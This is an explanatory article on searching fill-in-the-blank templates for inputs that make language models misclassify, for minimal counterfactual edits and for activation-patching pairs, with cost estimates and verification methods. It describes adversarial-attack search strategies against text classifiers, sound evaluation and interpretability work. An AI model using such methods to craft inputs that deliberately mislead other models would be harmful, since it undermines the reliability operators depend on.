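# Searching restricted templates for adversarial and counterfactual inputs to language models: cost and methods

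## What is being searched for, and in what space

A restricted template is a text in which most words are fixed and a few positions can vary, each over a short list of words. Researchers test language models by running them on the filled-in texts and looking for one that causes an error, or one that changes the model's output in a way that helps explain that output. Ten variable positions can produce millions of texts, so finding such a text is a search problem.

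A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. For any input, it computes a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a four-word example in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A forward pass is one such computation, from input to output probabilities. A gradient gives the rate at which a chosen output number would change as each of the model's internal numbers changes, including those in the vectors that represent the input tokens.

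A language model can also classify text through its next-token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin put a sentence into a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". This takes one forward pass and generates no text, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling. A forward pass on one input counts as one query, and a search's budget is the number of queries (or the amount of compute) it may use.

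### Templates, slots and assignments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models with templates. One template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", where braces mark the slots. Each slot has a candidate set, the list of entries it admits. The entries printed in the paper are "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first slot, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third. An assignment picks one entry for every slot, which gives one complete sentence, such as "I didn't love the food." CheckList forms every combination, so the printed entries give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Some entries are several tokens long, but the search treats each as a single choice.

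Someone has to write the lists of words that can fill a template's blanks, and Ribeiro and colleagues get suggestions from RoBERTa, a model that predicts hidden words. For the blank in "I really ___ the flight", it predicted "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". A person still has to sort the suggestions before using them, because "regret" is negative and the other three are positive.

Take as a running example a template with *n* = 10 slots and *k* = 5 tokens in each:

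> On [Monday] the [young] [driver] [quickly] [brought] the [blue] [parcel] to the [quiet] [office] in [Paris], and I was delighted.

Each of the ten slots has five possible fillers, such as five weekdays for the first and five cities for the last, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 assignments. The fixed ending determines the sentiment, so "positive" is the right label for every assignment, provided the lists contain only neutral words.

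The search space is the set of all assignments that the template and its constraints allow. If *A*ᵢ is the candidate set of slot *i*, then

*S* = { *a* ∈ *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ : *a* meets every constraint }.

A constraint might require two name slots to hold different names. The running template has no constraints. The definition follows Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020). In *Searching for a Search Method*, they split an attack on a text model into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that alters the text, and a search algorithm. They object that many papers change the space and the algorithm together. A looser space holds more failing inputs, so the success rate may rise even if the new algorithm is no better. A template removes that ambiguity because it fixes the transformation and the constraints before the search begins.

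A single-slot change turns one assignment in *S* into another that differs from it in exactly one slot. Each assignment of the running template allows 10 × 4 = 40 such changes. The edit distance between two assignments is the number of slots in which they differ, here at most 10. An interaction is present when the effect of a token in one slot depends on the token in another, as when "blue" lowers the probability of "positive" only if the parcel goes to Paris. Interactions make the search hard, because without them one could pick the best token for each slot separately.

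### Three goals in one space

**An adversarial input** is any allowed input on which the model behaves wrongly. In the usual definition, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives it, an adversarial example is a modified sample that stays similar to its original but alters the prediction. A template does not need the original, since every assignment is already an acceptable test sentence. The search wants some *a* in *S* to which the model gives a wrong label. Yoo and colleagues use the score

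score(*a*) = 1 − *p*(correct label | *a*),

which the search tries to raise. If there are two labels and one rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, the model fails exactly when the score passes 0.5. With more labels the score is only a guide, and success means that some wrong label has overtaken the right one. The search stops at the first failure or when the budget runs out.

**A minimal counterfactual** needs an original, *a*⁰. The task is to find the input *a* with the smallest edit distance from *a*⁰ that the model labels differently. Published definitions share this core. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) asks for the fewest edits to a film review that change its class, and *CoCoGEC* (2026), on grammar correction, asks for changes that are "minimal yet necessary". *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*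 (2020) measures size by the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted. A template permits only substitutions, so the natural measure is the number of changed slots.

A counterfactual may change the true answer, but an adversarial input must preserve it. Pope and Fern (2021) make this distinction in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, noting that an adversary also tries to keep a human reader's classification unchanged. They search for counterfactuals even when the model misclassified the original input, a case that standard attack software skips. If a slot in the CheckList template allowed both "really" and "didn't", swapping one for the other would change the true label, so the model's prediction should change too. In the running template, no assignment changes the true label, so any change from a correct prediction is also an error.

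The stopping rule needs more thought here because the first flip found may not be the smallest. Pope and Fern rank candidates by the model's probability for the desired class minus the fraction of tokens changed, cap that fraction (at 15% in their main comparison), and return the first candidate that flips the label. The resulting change is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest. Continuing the search without recording past successes is worse, because it can lose a successful flip. *iFlip* (2026) reports a run in which a model repeatedly rewrote a sentence to turn a classifier's label from "neutral" to "contradiction". The second rewrite succeeded, but the third and fourth, which were longer and more convoluted, were labeled "neutral" again. A search that continues after a flip should keep the best flip found so far, and must rule out every smaller change to establish that this flip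 is minimal.

**A patch input** is paired with another input to test an explanation of the model's internals. It supplies activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, which are inserted into the model's run on the other input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes this technique, activation patching, as three forward passes. The first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The second runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the model now outputs "Paris" when it did not before, that component matters for the answer. One can also copy in the opposite direction, in which case the Colosseum prompt is the patch input.

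Such a test can reveal only what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of slots to change determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary".

| Names in the altered sentence | What changed | What patching can then trace |
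|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | new names, same pattern | where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | the other name repeats | the value and position of the name to be predicted |
| John and Mary … Alice | no name repeats | whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | every name, and no repeat | all the relevant components |

The experiments in the middle two rows alter the same slot but test different things. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes, which help identify what each component tracks.

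Choosing a patch input by hand in this way involves no search. A search is needed to find the pair of inputs on which a circuit, a small part of the model claimed to do the whole task, fails worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, score a pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output, which is zero when the two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The search runs over pairs of assignments, so the running template has 20 slots to fill instead of 10. No threshold defines success, so the search continues until the budget is used up, and the result is the largest divergence found or a high percentile.

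### One failure, the worst failure, or the share of failures

For each of these goals, how much of the space must be searched depends on what one wants to know about it. To show that a model can fail, the search can stop at the first failing assignment. Finding the worst case is harder, because one cannot tell from an assignment's score whether another scores higher. It requires exhaustive search, which means running the model on every assignment in the space, unless an assignment reaches a known maximum score or there is some other proof that none scores higher.

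Estimating how common failures are means estimating the success density, the share of the search space that meets the goal, and this requires a random sample of a size fixed in advance. If exactly one assignment of the running template fails, the density is about one in ten million, and a random sample of 1,000 has roughly a one in ten thousand chance of containing that assignment. A low estimated density is therefore weak evidence about whether a failure exists.

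Ribeiro and colleagues report rates of this kind. Google's commercial sentiment model, which they tested in November 2019, failed 76.4% of the negation cases. This figure gives equal weight to every combination of entries on the lists, and different lists would give a different figure. The "attack success rate" in Yoo and colleagues is a different measure, the share of original texts for which a search found at least one failing variant. It can be 100% even if failing variants are extremely rare in every text's search space.

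### What the model returns

The methods a searcher can use depend on what feedback each query returns. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts attacks on text models into gradient-based, score-based and decision-based attacks, and blind attacks (which receive no feedback).

When only labels are available (the decision-based case), every assignment that does not fail looks the same, so the results don't show which changes lead closer to a failure. A search can enumerate assignments, sample them at random, or use a set that covers the combinations systematically. It can also start from an assignment that already fails and move back towards the original, keeping only steps that preserve the failure. The Boundary Attack, which NIST describes as a random walk along the decision boundary, works this way. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) studies text attacks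 under this restriction.

Output probabilities let a search measure progress before the model fails. If one token swap lowers the probability of the right label from 0.98 to 0.90, the predicted label stays the same, but the drop shows that the swap helped. Greedy, beam and population searches all use such differences, as do sampling methods that favour promising regions. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) calls access to class probabilities the most prevalent setting in real applications. That may be true of classifiers behind an interface, but a chat service that returns only text gives its users labels at best.

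Computing gradients requires the model's weights. A searcher can use them to estimate the effects of many token swaps without a separate query for each, though the estimates need checking with real forward passes. A searcher without the weights can compute gradients on a substitute model and try the resulting inputs on the target, which is called transfer. Patch inputs require access to the target model's internals, even when the search uses only forward passes, because the experiment itself reads and overwrites activations.

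### Why restrict the template

An unrestricted search over all token strings would find more failures, but many would be on gibberish inputs. A template keeps its sentences well formed if each of its lists contains words of one grammatical kind. The way an input is altered can also affect an experiment's results. For patching experiments, Zhang and Nanda compared replacing key tokens with similar ones to adding random noise to the vectors that represent them. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older open model, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that real text never produces, and offer tentative evidence for this. They recommend replacing tokens with similar ones of equal length.

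CheckList can match "a" or "an" to the noun that follows, but *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) points out that it cannot maintain agreement between several parts of a sentence, as languages with richer inflection require. In those languages, filling the slots independently would produce grammatical errors, and a model might fail because of them.

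Restricting the search to a template also means the correct answer is known for every input. In one *LoNLI* (2021) template, the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are {ADJ}" entails "{NAME1} is {ADJ}" whatever the names and adjective, so a person only has to label the template once. Otherwise, a person would have to check each candidate failure to see whether the model or the test was wrong, which would make a search through millions of inputs impractical.

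Finally, a template lets the tester trace a failure to a slot. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped only the place names in airline tweets, Google's model changed its prediction in 20.8% of the tests, and only the place name could have caused the change. The same reasoning applies to any two assignments that differ in one slot, if one passes and the other fails. But it shows only that the swap causes the failure when the other nine tokens stay as they are. If the slots interact, the same swap may have no effect when the driver is old or the parcel is red.

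## Counting the inputs and pricing a full enumeration

A tester who changes only one slot at a time may miss failures caused by interactions between slots. For the running template, testing the single-slot changes takes 41 queries, including one for the original, while testing every combination takes 9,765,625. The tester can check whether the full search is affordable by multiplying the number of combinations by the price of a query.

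### The size of the whole space

Without constraints, the choice in one slot leaves every choice open in the next, so the lengths of the lists multiply. If slot *i* admits *k*ᵢ tokens, the number of assignments is

*N* = *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ.

If every slot allows *k* tokens, this becomes *N* = *k*ⁿ. For synonym attacks, Yoo and colleagues count (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered versions of a text, where *W* is the number of words and *T* is the number of substitutes for each word. Their *T* excludes the original word, so *k* = *T* + 1, and they subtract 1 for the unaltered text. They conclude that the space is far too large to search exhaustively. That is true of a whole review in which any word may change, but a template with a few slots can be small enough to search in full.

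For a fixed total number of tokens, the space is largest when the lists are equally long. The running template has ten slots with five tokens each, for a total of 50. If five slots had two tokens each and the other five had eight each, the total would still be 50, but the number of assignments would fall to 2⁵ × 8⁵ = 1,048,576, about a ninth of the original number.

A tester who needs a smaller search space usually does better to fix a few slots at a single token each than to shorten every list. Dropping one token from each of the ten five-token lists removes ten tokens and leaves 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 assignments. Fixing two slots removes only eight tokens but leaves fewer assignments, 5⁸ = 390,625. However, the search can then no longer find any failure that depends on those two slots changing.

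### The inputs within a few changes of an original

A search for a counterfactual often needs only the neighbourhood of the original input. To count the inputs that differ from it in exactly *j* slots, first choose which slots change. There are C(*n*, *j*) = *n*! / (*j*! (*n* − *j*)!) ways to do this. Each chosen slot can then take any of its *k* − 1 other tokens, which gives (*k* − 1)ʲ fillings. The number of inputs within *d* changes, including the original, is therefore

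*B*(*d*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (*k* − 1)ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *d*.

For the running template, allowing up to two changes gives 1 + 10 × 4 + 45 × 16 = 761 inputs. The times below assume 1,000 queries a second.

| Changes, *d* | Inputs with exactly *d* changes | Inputs with at most *d* changes | Time for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 41 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2 | 720 | 761 | 0.8 seconds |
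| 3 | 7,680 | 8,441 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 53,760 | 62,201 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 258,048 | 320,249 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9,765,625 | 2.7 hours |

When *d* reaches *n*, the sum equals *k*ⁿ, the total number of assignments, by the binomial theorem. About 77% of the assignments differ from any given original in seven, eight or nine slots, and fewer than one in a thousand differ in three or fewer.

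The neighbourhood also grows much more slowly than the whole space as slots are added. With 20 slots of five tokens, 76,081 inputs are within three changes, and testing them all takes 76 seconds. A tester can therefore check every change of up to three slots even when the template's full space is too large to enumerate.

Lists of unequal length need a small extension. Write one factor, 1 + (*k*ᵢ − 1)*x*, for each slot and multiply the factors together. The coefficient of *x*ʲ is then the number of inputs with exactly *j* changes. The twelve-sentence CheckList template, with lists of two, two and three entries, gives

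(1 + *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 + 2*x*) = 1 + 4*x* + 5*x*² + 2*x*³.

So four of the sentences differ from the original in one slot, five in two slots and two in all three.

### Ten slots, twenty slots and pairs

At 1,000 queries a second, enumerating the 5¹⁰ assignments of the running template takes 9,766 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. A template with 20 such slots has 5²⁰ assignments, about 95 trillion, and enumerating them takes about 3,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a tenfold increase in speed allows only about 1.4 more five-token slots in the same time. Even at a million queries a second, the 20-slot template would take about three years.

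Searching over pairs of inputs becomes infeasible with half as many slots as searching over single inputs. A template with *N* = *k*ⁿ assignments has *N*² = *k*²ⁿ ordered pairs, so the running template has exactly as many pairs as the 20-slot template has inputs. The pairs are ordered because order matters in activation patching. If it did not, there would be about half as many pairs, and querying them all would take some 1,500 years.

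A tester looking for the pair of inputs on which a circuit fails worst can run the full model once on each of the 9,765,625 inputs and save the outputs and activations. But inserting one input's activations into the run on another starts a new computation, so each pair still needs its own forward pass, and the number of passes still grows with the square of the number of inputs.

Restricting which inputs may be paired helps more. If the two inputs must differ in exactly one slot, there are 9,765,625 × 40 = 390,625,000 ordered pairs, which take four and a half days. Allowing up to two differences, and counting each input's pairing with itself, raises the number to 7.4 billion and the time to 86 days. Such a restriction suits an experiment meant to isolate one feature of the sentence, but it may well exclude the worst pair overall.

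### Spaces that researchers have enumerated

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, ran this kind of enumeration on real sentences. They trained small classifiers on SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), whose sentences are positive or negative, and AG News, whose texts fall into four classes. In the character experiments, each letter could change to an adjacent letter on an American keyboard. In the word experiments, which used only SST, a word could change to a synonym with the same part of speech from the paraphrase database PPDB.

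The exhaustive check ran the classifier on every variant of each test sentence, up to a set number of changes. A sentence passed only if the classifier labeled every variant correctly. The largest number of variants for any one sentence was as follows:

| Experiment | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
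| AG News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | not given |

The neighbourhood formula reproduces the character figures exactly. Each character has only one alternative, so *k* − 1 = 1 and the count is a sum of binomial coefficients. With 205 changeable characters, allowing one typo gives 1 + 205 = 206 inputs, a second adds 20,910 to make 21,116, and a third adds 1,414,910 to make 1,436,026. The AG News figures fit 721 changeable characters, since 1 + 721 = 722 and 722 + 259,560 = 260,282. A third typo adds 62,207,880 variants, so the value for the empty cell is 62,468,162.

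Huang and colleagues also count 2,951 variants of the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typos. The sentence has 26 letters, which gives 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three. Unlike the figures in the table, this count excludes the original sentence.

The word figures don't fit a single value of *k*, because some words have many synonyms and others have none. If each of the 48 substitutes belonged to a different word, any two could appear together, and there would be 1 + 48 + 1,128 = 1,177 inputs within two changes. The measured maximum is 674, because some substitutes are synonyms for the same word and can't be used together.

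Full enumeration became infeasible at four typos on SST, three on AG News, and six synonym changes on SST. By the formula, the longest SST sentence has 72.9 million variants for four typos, about 51 times as many as for three. These classifiers had a single convolutional layer and took far less computation to run than a language model, but the check had to cover a whole test set (1,821 sentences for SST and 7,600 texts for AG News). The running template's space is nearly seven times as large as the largest in the table, but enumerating one template may take less computation than enumerating a thousand sentences. The enumeration was worthwhile because it exposed failures that a heuristic attack had missed and provided a standard for judging a faster method, which bounds the worst case in two forward passes.

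### How constraints shrink the space

A constraint removes assignments, but how much work it saves depends on whether the tester can apply it before building full sentences. If two slots draw on the same five names and must hold different ones, they have 5 × 4 = 20 fillings instead of 25. A ten-slot template with five options per slot and this constraint therefore has 7,812,500 assignments. A program can skip repeated names as it fills the two slots, so it builds only the sentences that satisfy the constraint.

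Grammatical agreement works the same way. If a noun slot has three singular and two plural nouns, and a verb slot has three singular and two plural verbs, there are 3 × 3 = 9 valid singular combinations and 2 × 2 = 4 valid plural ones, for a total of 13 out of 25. An article that must match its noun, such as "a" or "an", adds no choices.

*Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang et al., 2024) lists the constraints in each of eleven published attacks. Part-of-speech rules and minimum similarity between a word and its substitute shorten the list of substitutes for each word. Stop-word rules reduce an exhaustive search the most, because they fix the slots that hold words such as "the".

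Sentence-level similarity is harder to use. A second model compares each altered sentence with the original and rejects it if the two are too different. Since the result depends on the combination of words, the program must build every sentence and run the filter on it, which saves money only if the filter is cheaper than the model under test. The number of sentences that will pass is unknown beforehand, but a tester can estimate it by filtering a random sample and multiplying *N* by the share that passes. Even a filter that rejects 99% of the sentences from the 20-slot template leaves 30 years of queries.

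List length matters far more to an exhaustive search than to a heuristic one. Zhan and colleagues attacked a BERT news classifier with a search that took the words one at a time, in order of estimated importance. Raising the number of candidate words per step from 10 to 50 increased the number of queries by 121% and the success rate by 19%. The effect was small for lists taken from dictionaries such as WordNet, which often contain few substitutes for a word. In a full enumeration of ten slots, the same increase in candidates would multiply the number of queries by 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

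### What one query costs

The counts so far leave out text length, but a longer query takes more compute. An entry of several tokens, such as a long city name, adds to the compute without changing *N*. (If each token of a three-token entry could vary freely over five values, the slot would become three slots with 125 fillings.) Entries of unequal length also waste compute when the model processes inputs in batches, because a program usually pads the shorter inputs to match the longest. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the text encoder ModernBERT, attributes much of that model's speed on inputs of mixed length to removing this padding.

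Labels can also be several tokens long. One forward pass is enough to compare single-token labels, but a longer label has to be appended to the text, so each label needs its own pass.

*PrefillOnly* (2025) describes software for jobs that need only one output token. Because no more tokens follow, the software can keep the intermediate results of only the most recent layer, instead of all layers. It can also determine in advance how long each job will take and schedule jobs accordingly. These changes let it handle up to four times as many queries per second.

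We allow 50 tokens per query for the running template, enough for the sentence and a short question about its sentiment. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports that, on inputs of 512 tokens, BERT, a small text encoder, processes 98,100 tokens a second and ModernBERT 76,200. If the speed per token is similar on short inputs, the two models can handle about 1,960 and 1,520 queries a second. The assumed rate of 1,000 is therefore realistic for a small model on one's own hardware.

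For models behind a paid interface, the cost can be calculated from the provider's price list. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its small model gpt-6-luna, and Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the same rates for Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's large model, GPT-6 Astra, cost a hundred times as much, at $10 and $50. A query with 50 input tokens and one output token therefore costs $0.0000055 on the small models and $0.00055 on the large one. Running all 5¹⁰ assignments costs about $54 on a small model or $5,400 on the large one. Both companies halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait, but even at half price the 20-slot template would cost about $260 million on a small model.

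The figure for the large model is a lower limit, because a query may produce many reasoning tokens before the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning effort settings from "low" to "max", and none of them turns reasoning off. At 1,000 output tokens per query, each query costs about five cents, and enumerating the running template costs $493,000. A single query that used the model's maximum of 128,000 output tokens would cost $6.40.

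Long outputs are slow as well as expensive, because the model generates them one token after another. NVIDIA reported in September 2025 that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated 18,370 tokens a second on one graphics processor. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 18 queries a second, so fully enumerating the running template would take about six days.

If the model samples its output at random, one answer per input can also miss failures that occur only some of the time. If the model fails on an input in 10% of its answers, 22 samples are needed for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. A full enumeration then requires 22 queries per assignment and can still miss the failure.

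Some of the cost is avoidable when inputs share a beginning. For text it has already processed and stored, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price on Haiku 5.5 and a twentieth on the larger Claude Opus 5.5. This helps if a long fixed instruction comes before the template, but it does little for the running template itself, which varies from its second word. Running a model that processes text from left to right on one's own hardware can save more. If the inputs are ordered so that the last slot changes fastest, most queries can reuse the computation for everything before "Paris" and recompute only the end of the sentence.

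Paid interfaces also limit the rate of requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a maximum of 13,000 requests a minute on the highest standard tier, so the running template would take at least twelve and a half hours. The batch service accepts 100,000 requests per batch, so the template would need 98 batches. That tier also has a monthly spending cap of $200,000, which makes little difference to an enumeration of this size with short answers but would stop one with long answers from a large model.

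The final table gives the largest number of slots *n* that a tester can enumerate for each list length *k*. The first column of results assumes a small model running 1,000 queries a second for one day. The others assume a budget of $1,000 at the half-price batch rates for the small and large OpenAI models above, with 50 input tokens per query. For a search over all pairs from one template, the limit is half of *n*, rounded down.

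| Tokens per slot, *k* | Small model, own hardware, one day | Small model, $1,000, one-token answers | Large model, $1,000, one-token answers | Large model, $1,000, 1,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 28 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| *Queries available* | *86.4 million* | *364 million* | *3.6 million* | *39,600* |

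## Covering every input without running every input

The enumeration limits above assume one complete run of the model for each assignment. A tester with the model's weights can sometimes exceed these limits by reusing computation between inputs or by proving something about many inputs at once. The savings depend on the model, and no known method is fast for every network.

### Why no general shortcut is known

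Deciding whether a template contains a failing assignment is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a proof for networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, *x*). The proof applies to a template as follows.

1. Give every slot two tokens, such as "young" and "old", and let the network read one as 1 and the other as 0. An assignment of *n* slots is then a string of *n* bits.
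2. Take any formula in 3-SAT form, for example (*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₃ or *x*₄). Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and the formula is true if every clause is true.
3. Compute "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. For a clause with terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, compute *y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
4. Add up the *y* values. With *m* clauses, the sum reaches *m* only if every clause is true. Count an output of *m* as the failure to be found.

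The network fails on some assignment exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding failures in every such network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed solution takes only one forward pass, but no known algorithm solves 3-SAT in time polynomial in the number of variables, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The problem can stay hard even for simpler networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for a class of narrow networks by packing all the bits into the base-4 digits of a single input number. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* treats almost exactly the template problem, with *k* choices for each word and at most *m* changed words, and finds it hard even for some convex classifiers. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, *Transformer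 Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) asks whether any input makes an encoder give a chosen output. For the idealised encoders it studies, no algorithm can always answer this if inputs can be any length. If the length is limited, as it is in a template, an algorithm can answer it, but the problem is still as hard as 3-SAT.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and exact for every network, if 3-SAT is as hard as it seems. A trained sentiment classifier may still be easier to check, because it is not built to encode a difficult formula and its slots may barely interact. The results also concern growth with *n*, so they don't rule out enumerating ten slots. Nor do they rule out incomplete methods, which prove some inputs safe and give no answer on others. Sälzer and colleagues note that all existing verifiers for transformers are incomplete.

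A searcher who can only run the model faces a stricter limit, and this limit doesn't depend on any assumption about 3-SAT. Suppose the model fails on one assignment of the running template and returns the same score on all the others. Each query then rules out only one assignment, so finding the failure takes 4,882,813 queries on average, whatever the method. A faster search has to use some knowledge of how the model computes its score.

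### Sharing the computation for common beginnings

The safest way to save computation in left-to-right models is to reuse stored computation when inputs share a beginning, as already mentioned. This doesn't change any results, because a token's internal results depend only on that token and the ones before it.

The assignments form a tree. The first slot has five branches, each of these has five more for the second slot, and so on. Without sharing, the running template needs 10 × 9,765,625 = 97,656,250 token computations, counting only the tokens in slots. With sharing, each node of the tree needs one:

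5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030.

This reduces the number of token computations by a factor of 8. In general, the sum is *k*(*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1), and the factor is close to *n*(*k* − 1)/*k*. For 20 slots the factor rises to 16, but about 119 trillion token computations remain. The number still grows as *k*ⁿ because the model must process at least the last token of every assignment separately. Memory is not an obstacle if the program finishes each branch before starting the next, because it only has to store the results for the current prefix.

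Sharing saves less when fixed words come after the last slot. Suppose each word and punctuation mark of the running sentence is one token, 22 in total, and a 28-token question follows, making up the 50 tokens assumed earlier. The six tokens after "Paris" and the whole question come after the last slot, so the model must process them again for every assignment. Sharing then reduces the total from 488 million token computations to 346 million, a factor of only 1.4. Putting the question before the sentence reduces the total to 73 million, a factor of 6.7, provided the model still answers with a label. A tester should therefore put as much fixed text as possible before the first slot.

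None of this works for encoders such as BERT, in which each token's results depend on the words on both sides of it.

### Discarding partial assignments

Prefix sharing still visits every assignment. To skip some, a search needs a way to judge a partial assignment before filling the remaining slots. Some problems allow a perfect test. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes how to reconstruct a text from the internal states it produced in a model. The method confirms each token before moving to the next, so the number of tests is at most the length of the text in tokens times the vocabulary size. For ten slots with five candidate tokens each, that would be at most 50 tests.

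A search for failures can't discard a partly filled template just because it looks harmless, since a failure may appear eight slots later. Branch and bound instead computes, at each node of the search tree, an upper bound on the score that any completion could reach. If the first three slots hold "Monday", "young" and "driver", and the other seven have five options each, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 completions. If failure requires the wrong label to have a probability above 0.5, and the bound shows that no completion can exceed 0.41, the search discards all 78,125 at once. A search for the worst case compares the bound with the highest score found so far, so finding a high-scoring input early lets it discard more completions later.

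The savings depend on how tight the bounds are. If they eliminate three of the five tokens at every node, leaving two branches, the search evaluates 5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 5,115 nodes. If they eliminate nothing, it evaluates all 12,207,030 nodes, which is more than the number of complete assignments. The result is exact in either case, as long as no bound is too low.

A search can branch on the network's internal units instead of on tokens, which is how *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the Reluplex algorithm. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once every unit is fixed in one of these two states, the rest of the problem is linear. This avoids a tree of inputs, but the tree of unit states can grow exponentially with the number of units.

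*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's response satisfies some condition. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then tightens them by repeatedly extending the most probable unfinished response. All the completions of a beginning together can't be more probable than the beginning itself, so leaving an improbable one unexplored has little effect on the bounds. This method doesn't work for input templates, because the tester chooses the input and there is no probability that shrinks as the sentence gets longer. The bound has to come from analyzing the network instead.

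### Pushing intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest such analysis. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that contains its value for every allowed input and computes the intervals layer by layer. Huang and colleagues applied it to the synonym and typo experiments described earlier.

They first enclosed all the altered sentences in one region. A sentence enters the network as a list of word vectors, which together form one long vector. Let *x* be the vector of the original sentence and *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ the vectors of the sentences with a single substitution. For up to *d* substitutions, the region is the convex hull (the smallest convex shape) around the points *x* and *x* + *d*(*p*ᵢ − *x*). A sentence with *d* substitutions lies inside it because its vector is the average of *d* of these corners. All 9,765,625 assignments of the running template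 therefore fit in a region with 41 corners, one for the original and one for each of the 40 single-slot changes.

The bounds then pass through the network in three stages.

1. The program runs the first layer on every corner and records the lowest and highest value of each unit. If the layer computes weighted sums followed by an increasing function such as ReLU, no point in the region can fall outside these limits.
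2. In each later layer, a unit computes a weighted sum of the units before it. To find its lowest possible value, the program uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite limits.
3. At the output, the program compares the lowest possible logit of the correct label with the highest possible logit of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no allowed substitution can change the prediction.

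Beyond the first layer, this takes about as much compute as two forward passes, one for the lower limits and one for the upper. The certificate can rule out failures but can't prove that one exists. If the intervals overlap, there may be a failing sentence, or the bounds may be too loose.

A small network shows where the looseness comes from. Let two slots supply the numbers *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and let the network compute

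*u* = max(0, *a* + *b*), *v* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), output = *u* − 2*v*.

The output is 1 if exactly one slot holds a 1, and 0 otherwise. Interval propagation bounds *u* between 0 and 2 and, separately, *v* between 0 and 1, so its interval for the output runs from −2 to 2. The upper end combines *u* = 2 with *v* = 0, which no input produces. If failure means an output above 1.5, the network never fails, but interval propagation can't prove this.

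Branching on *a* helps. With *a* fixed at 0, *u* lies between 0 and 1 and *v* is 0, so the output can't exceed 1 and the search can discard both completions. With *a* fixed at 1, the upper limit is still 2, so the search has to run the two remaining inputs. In total, the search computes three bounds and runs two inputs, which is more work than running all four. The method can save work only where one bound rules out many assignments.

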